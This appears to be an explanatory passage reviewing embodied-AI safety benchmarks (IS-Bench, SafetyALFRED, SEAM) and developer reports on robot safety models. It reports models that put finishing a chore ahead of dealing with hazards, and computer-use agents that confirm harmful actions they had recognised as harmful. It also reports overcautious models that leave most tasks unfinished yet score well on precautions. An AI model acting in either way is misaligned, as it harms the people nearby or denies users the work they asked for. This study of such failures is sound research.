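Some hazards appear only once the robot has started a task. In *IS-Bench*, a robot asked to put an apple on a plate may open the cabinet and find that the plate is dirty. If it puts the apple down and then wipes the plate, the kitchen looks fine at the end, but the apple has touched the dirt. *IS-Bench* therefore checks each precaution at the step where it matters. The robot has to wipe the plate before placing the apple, and turn off the stove after using it.

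The benchmark has 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 risks, about a quarter of which the robot must deal with before a particular step. The researchers tested each model with three kinds of reminder. One told it in general terms to consider safety hazards. Another told it to list the risks before planning. The last gave it the exact conditions to meet, such as the stove being off. The results, published in June 2025, include these three models:

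| Model and reminder | Tasks finished | Tasks finished safely | Precautions taken before a risky step | Precautions taken after a risky step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o, list the risks | 53.8% | 33.8% | 44.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o, exact conditions | 76.3% | 67.5% | 94.1% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, general | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, list the risks | 75.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% | 84.9% |
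| Gemini 2.5 Pro, exact conditions | 66.3% | 58.8% | 100.0% | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, general | 76.3% | 38.8% | 23.5% | 82.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, list the risks | 56.3% | 33.8% | 51.7% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exact conditions | 83.8% | 66.3% | 91.2% | 86.2% |

With a general reminder, all three models were much better at dealing with a risk after they had created it than at preventing it. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can often work out the later precaution from its own record of actions. For example, if the record shows that it has just turned on the stove, it can infer that the stove needs turning off. To take a precaution beforehand, it has to pick out the relevant detail in the pictures and predict what its next step would do.

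Listing the risks made GPT-4o more cautious but did not make it finish more tasks safely. The share of tasks it finished unsafely fell from 47.5% to 20.0%, mostly because it left more tasks unfinished. The benchmark gives every risk the same weight, although preventing a kitchen fire justifies leaving a task unfinished more than keeping an apple off a slightly dirty plate does.

The precaution scores count only risks that the robot actually triggers, so a robot that does very little can score well. With the exact conditions, one Qwen model took every precaution required before a risky step but finished fewer than 2% of its tasks. The benchmark also doesn't penalise unnecessary precautions. Lu and colleagues point out that only the robot changes anything in their simulation. The benchmark therefore can't test whether a robot would help a person who was about to slip.

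Better information about the scene doesn't seem to be enough for a model to anticipate hazards. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) reports a test from July 2026 in which Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small model, received a structured description of its surroundings. It still handled only 19.2% of the risks that needed action before a step, compared with 57.5% of those that needed action afterwards. The paper concludes that the model could not anticipate how its next action might set off a hazard.

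### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that recognise a hazard when asked also deal with it during a task. Its 30 simulated kitchens contained six kinds of hazard, such as a phone in a sink where the robot was about to wash a knife. One copy of each model answered questions about whether the scene was dangerous, and another, given a household task, chose the robot's next action. The April 2026 results are for models that also received an accurate written description of the scene.

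| Model | Hazards recognised when asked | Hazards dealt with during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% | 60.1% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 77.9% | 45.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 60.8% | 12.3% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 57.2% | 19.7% |

With pictures alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell to 52.5% and 33.1%. The gap between recognising hazards and dealing with them also varied widely by type of hazard. Given descriptions, the model recognised and dealt with every fire hazard, the category that includes a lit hob. It recognised 76.5% of trip and fall hazards but dealt with only 11.8%, which match 13 and 2 cases out of 17. The researchers tested this model on only 100 examples because of the cost.

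The planning copy's task was to deal with hazards as well as finish the chore, and its prompt included an example of doing so. A robot with no such prompt would probably do worse. However, some of the gap between the two copies may reflect stricter scoring. To succeed, the planning copy had to choose one particular action and label its purpose as removing a hazard, while the question-answering copy could describe the danger in its own words.

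Inability to plan doesn't explain the rest, since Qwen 3 VL 32B chose the expected action 80.7% of the time when there was no hazard to deal with. Most of the wrong actions the models chose were steps towards finishing the chore, and Torres-Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the models put the task ahead of safety.

In *SafetyALFRED*, the copy of the model that recognised the hazard never told the copy doing the chore, so the result need not conflict with *IS-Bench*, where models mainly struggled to notice risks and usually complied once they were told the exact conditions. The *SafetyALFRED* result shows that a model can recognise a danger when asked about it but fail to consider it unprompted. When the researchers passed on the warnings, Qwen 3 VL 32B dealt with 32.5% of hazards instead of 19.7%. Its score for misused appliances rose from 0.7% to 71.1%, but its score for fire hazards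 fell from 71.2% to 43.7%. "The stove must be off" may be easier to act on than a general warning about the stove, because it states what the robot has to achieve.

Software agents show a similar gap. *SEAM* (2026) found that agents operating a computer often identified a harm when asked about it but still confirmed the harmful action. Agents said they should stop in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the important fact about a person was on the current screen, but in only 2–14% when they had read it several screens earlier. These agents had no bodies, but a home robot could have the same problem if it saw a lit hob before going to another room.

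A robot that acted on every hazard it recognised would have the same trouble with false alarms as the care robot in the hall. In *SafetyALFRED*, nearly all the models reported a hazard more than half the time in kitchens where the researchers had put none. The planning copies ignored most of these false alarms. Closing the gap between recognising hazards and acting on them is therefore useful only if recognition also becomes more accurate.

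Torres-Fonseca and colleagues used recorded sequences and supplied the correct history of actions at each step, so one mistake could not lead to another. They regard their results as a best case and expect the gap to be wider in real homes.

### What developers report about current robots

These tests mostly used models that have since been replaced, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as scores for robots on sale now. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported significant gains for Gemini Robotics ER 2 in following safety instructions and monitoring people's safety. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and has it resume work once the area is clear. Like a separation rule, this protects people only from the robot's own movements.

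Parada also announced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for how well the reasoning model supervises the model that moves the robot. It measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is uncertain. The announcement gives no scores for the benchmark. Asking for help is a low-risk form of initiative, and it suits the case of the lit hob, where a carer might have a minute or two to respond.

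Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes but together they can stop an accident. A language model that recognises unfamiliar dangers can be one safeguard, and a safety filter that limits the robot's movements if the model is wrong can be another. But the filter only limits movements, so it can't make the robot respond to a danger the model hasn't noticed, such as a pan left on the hob.
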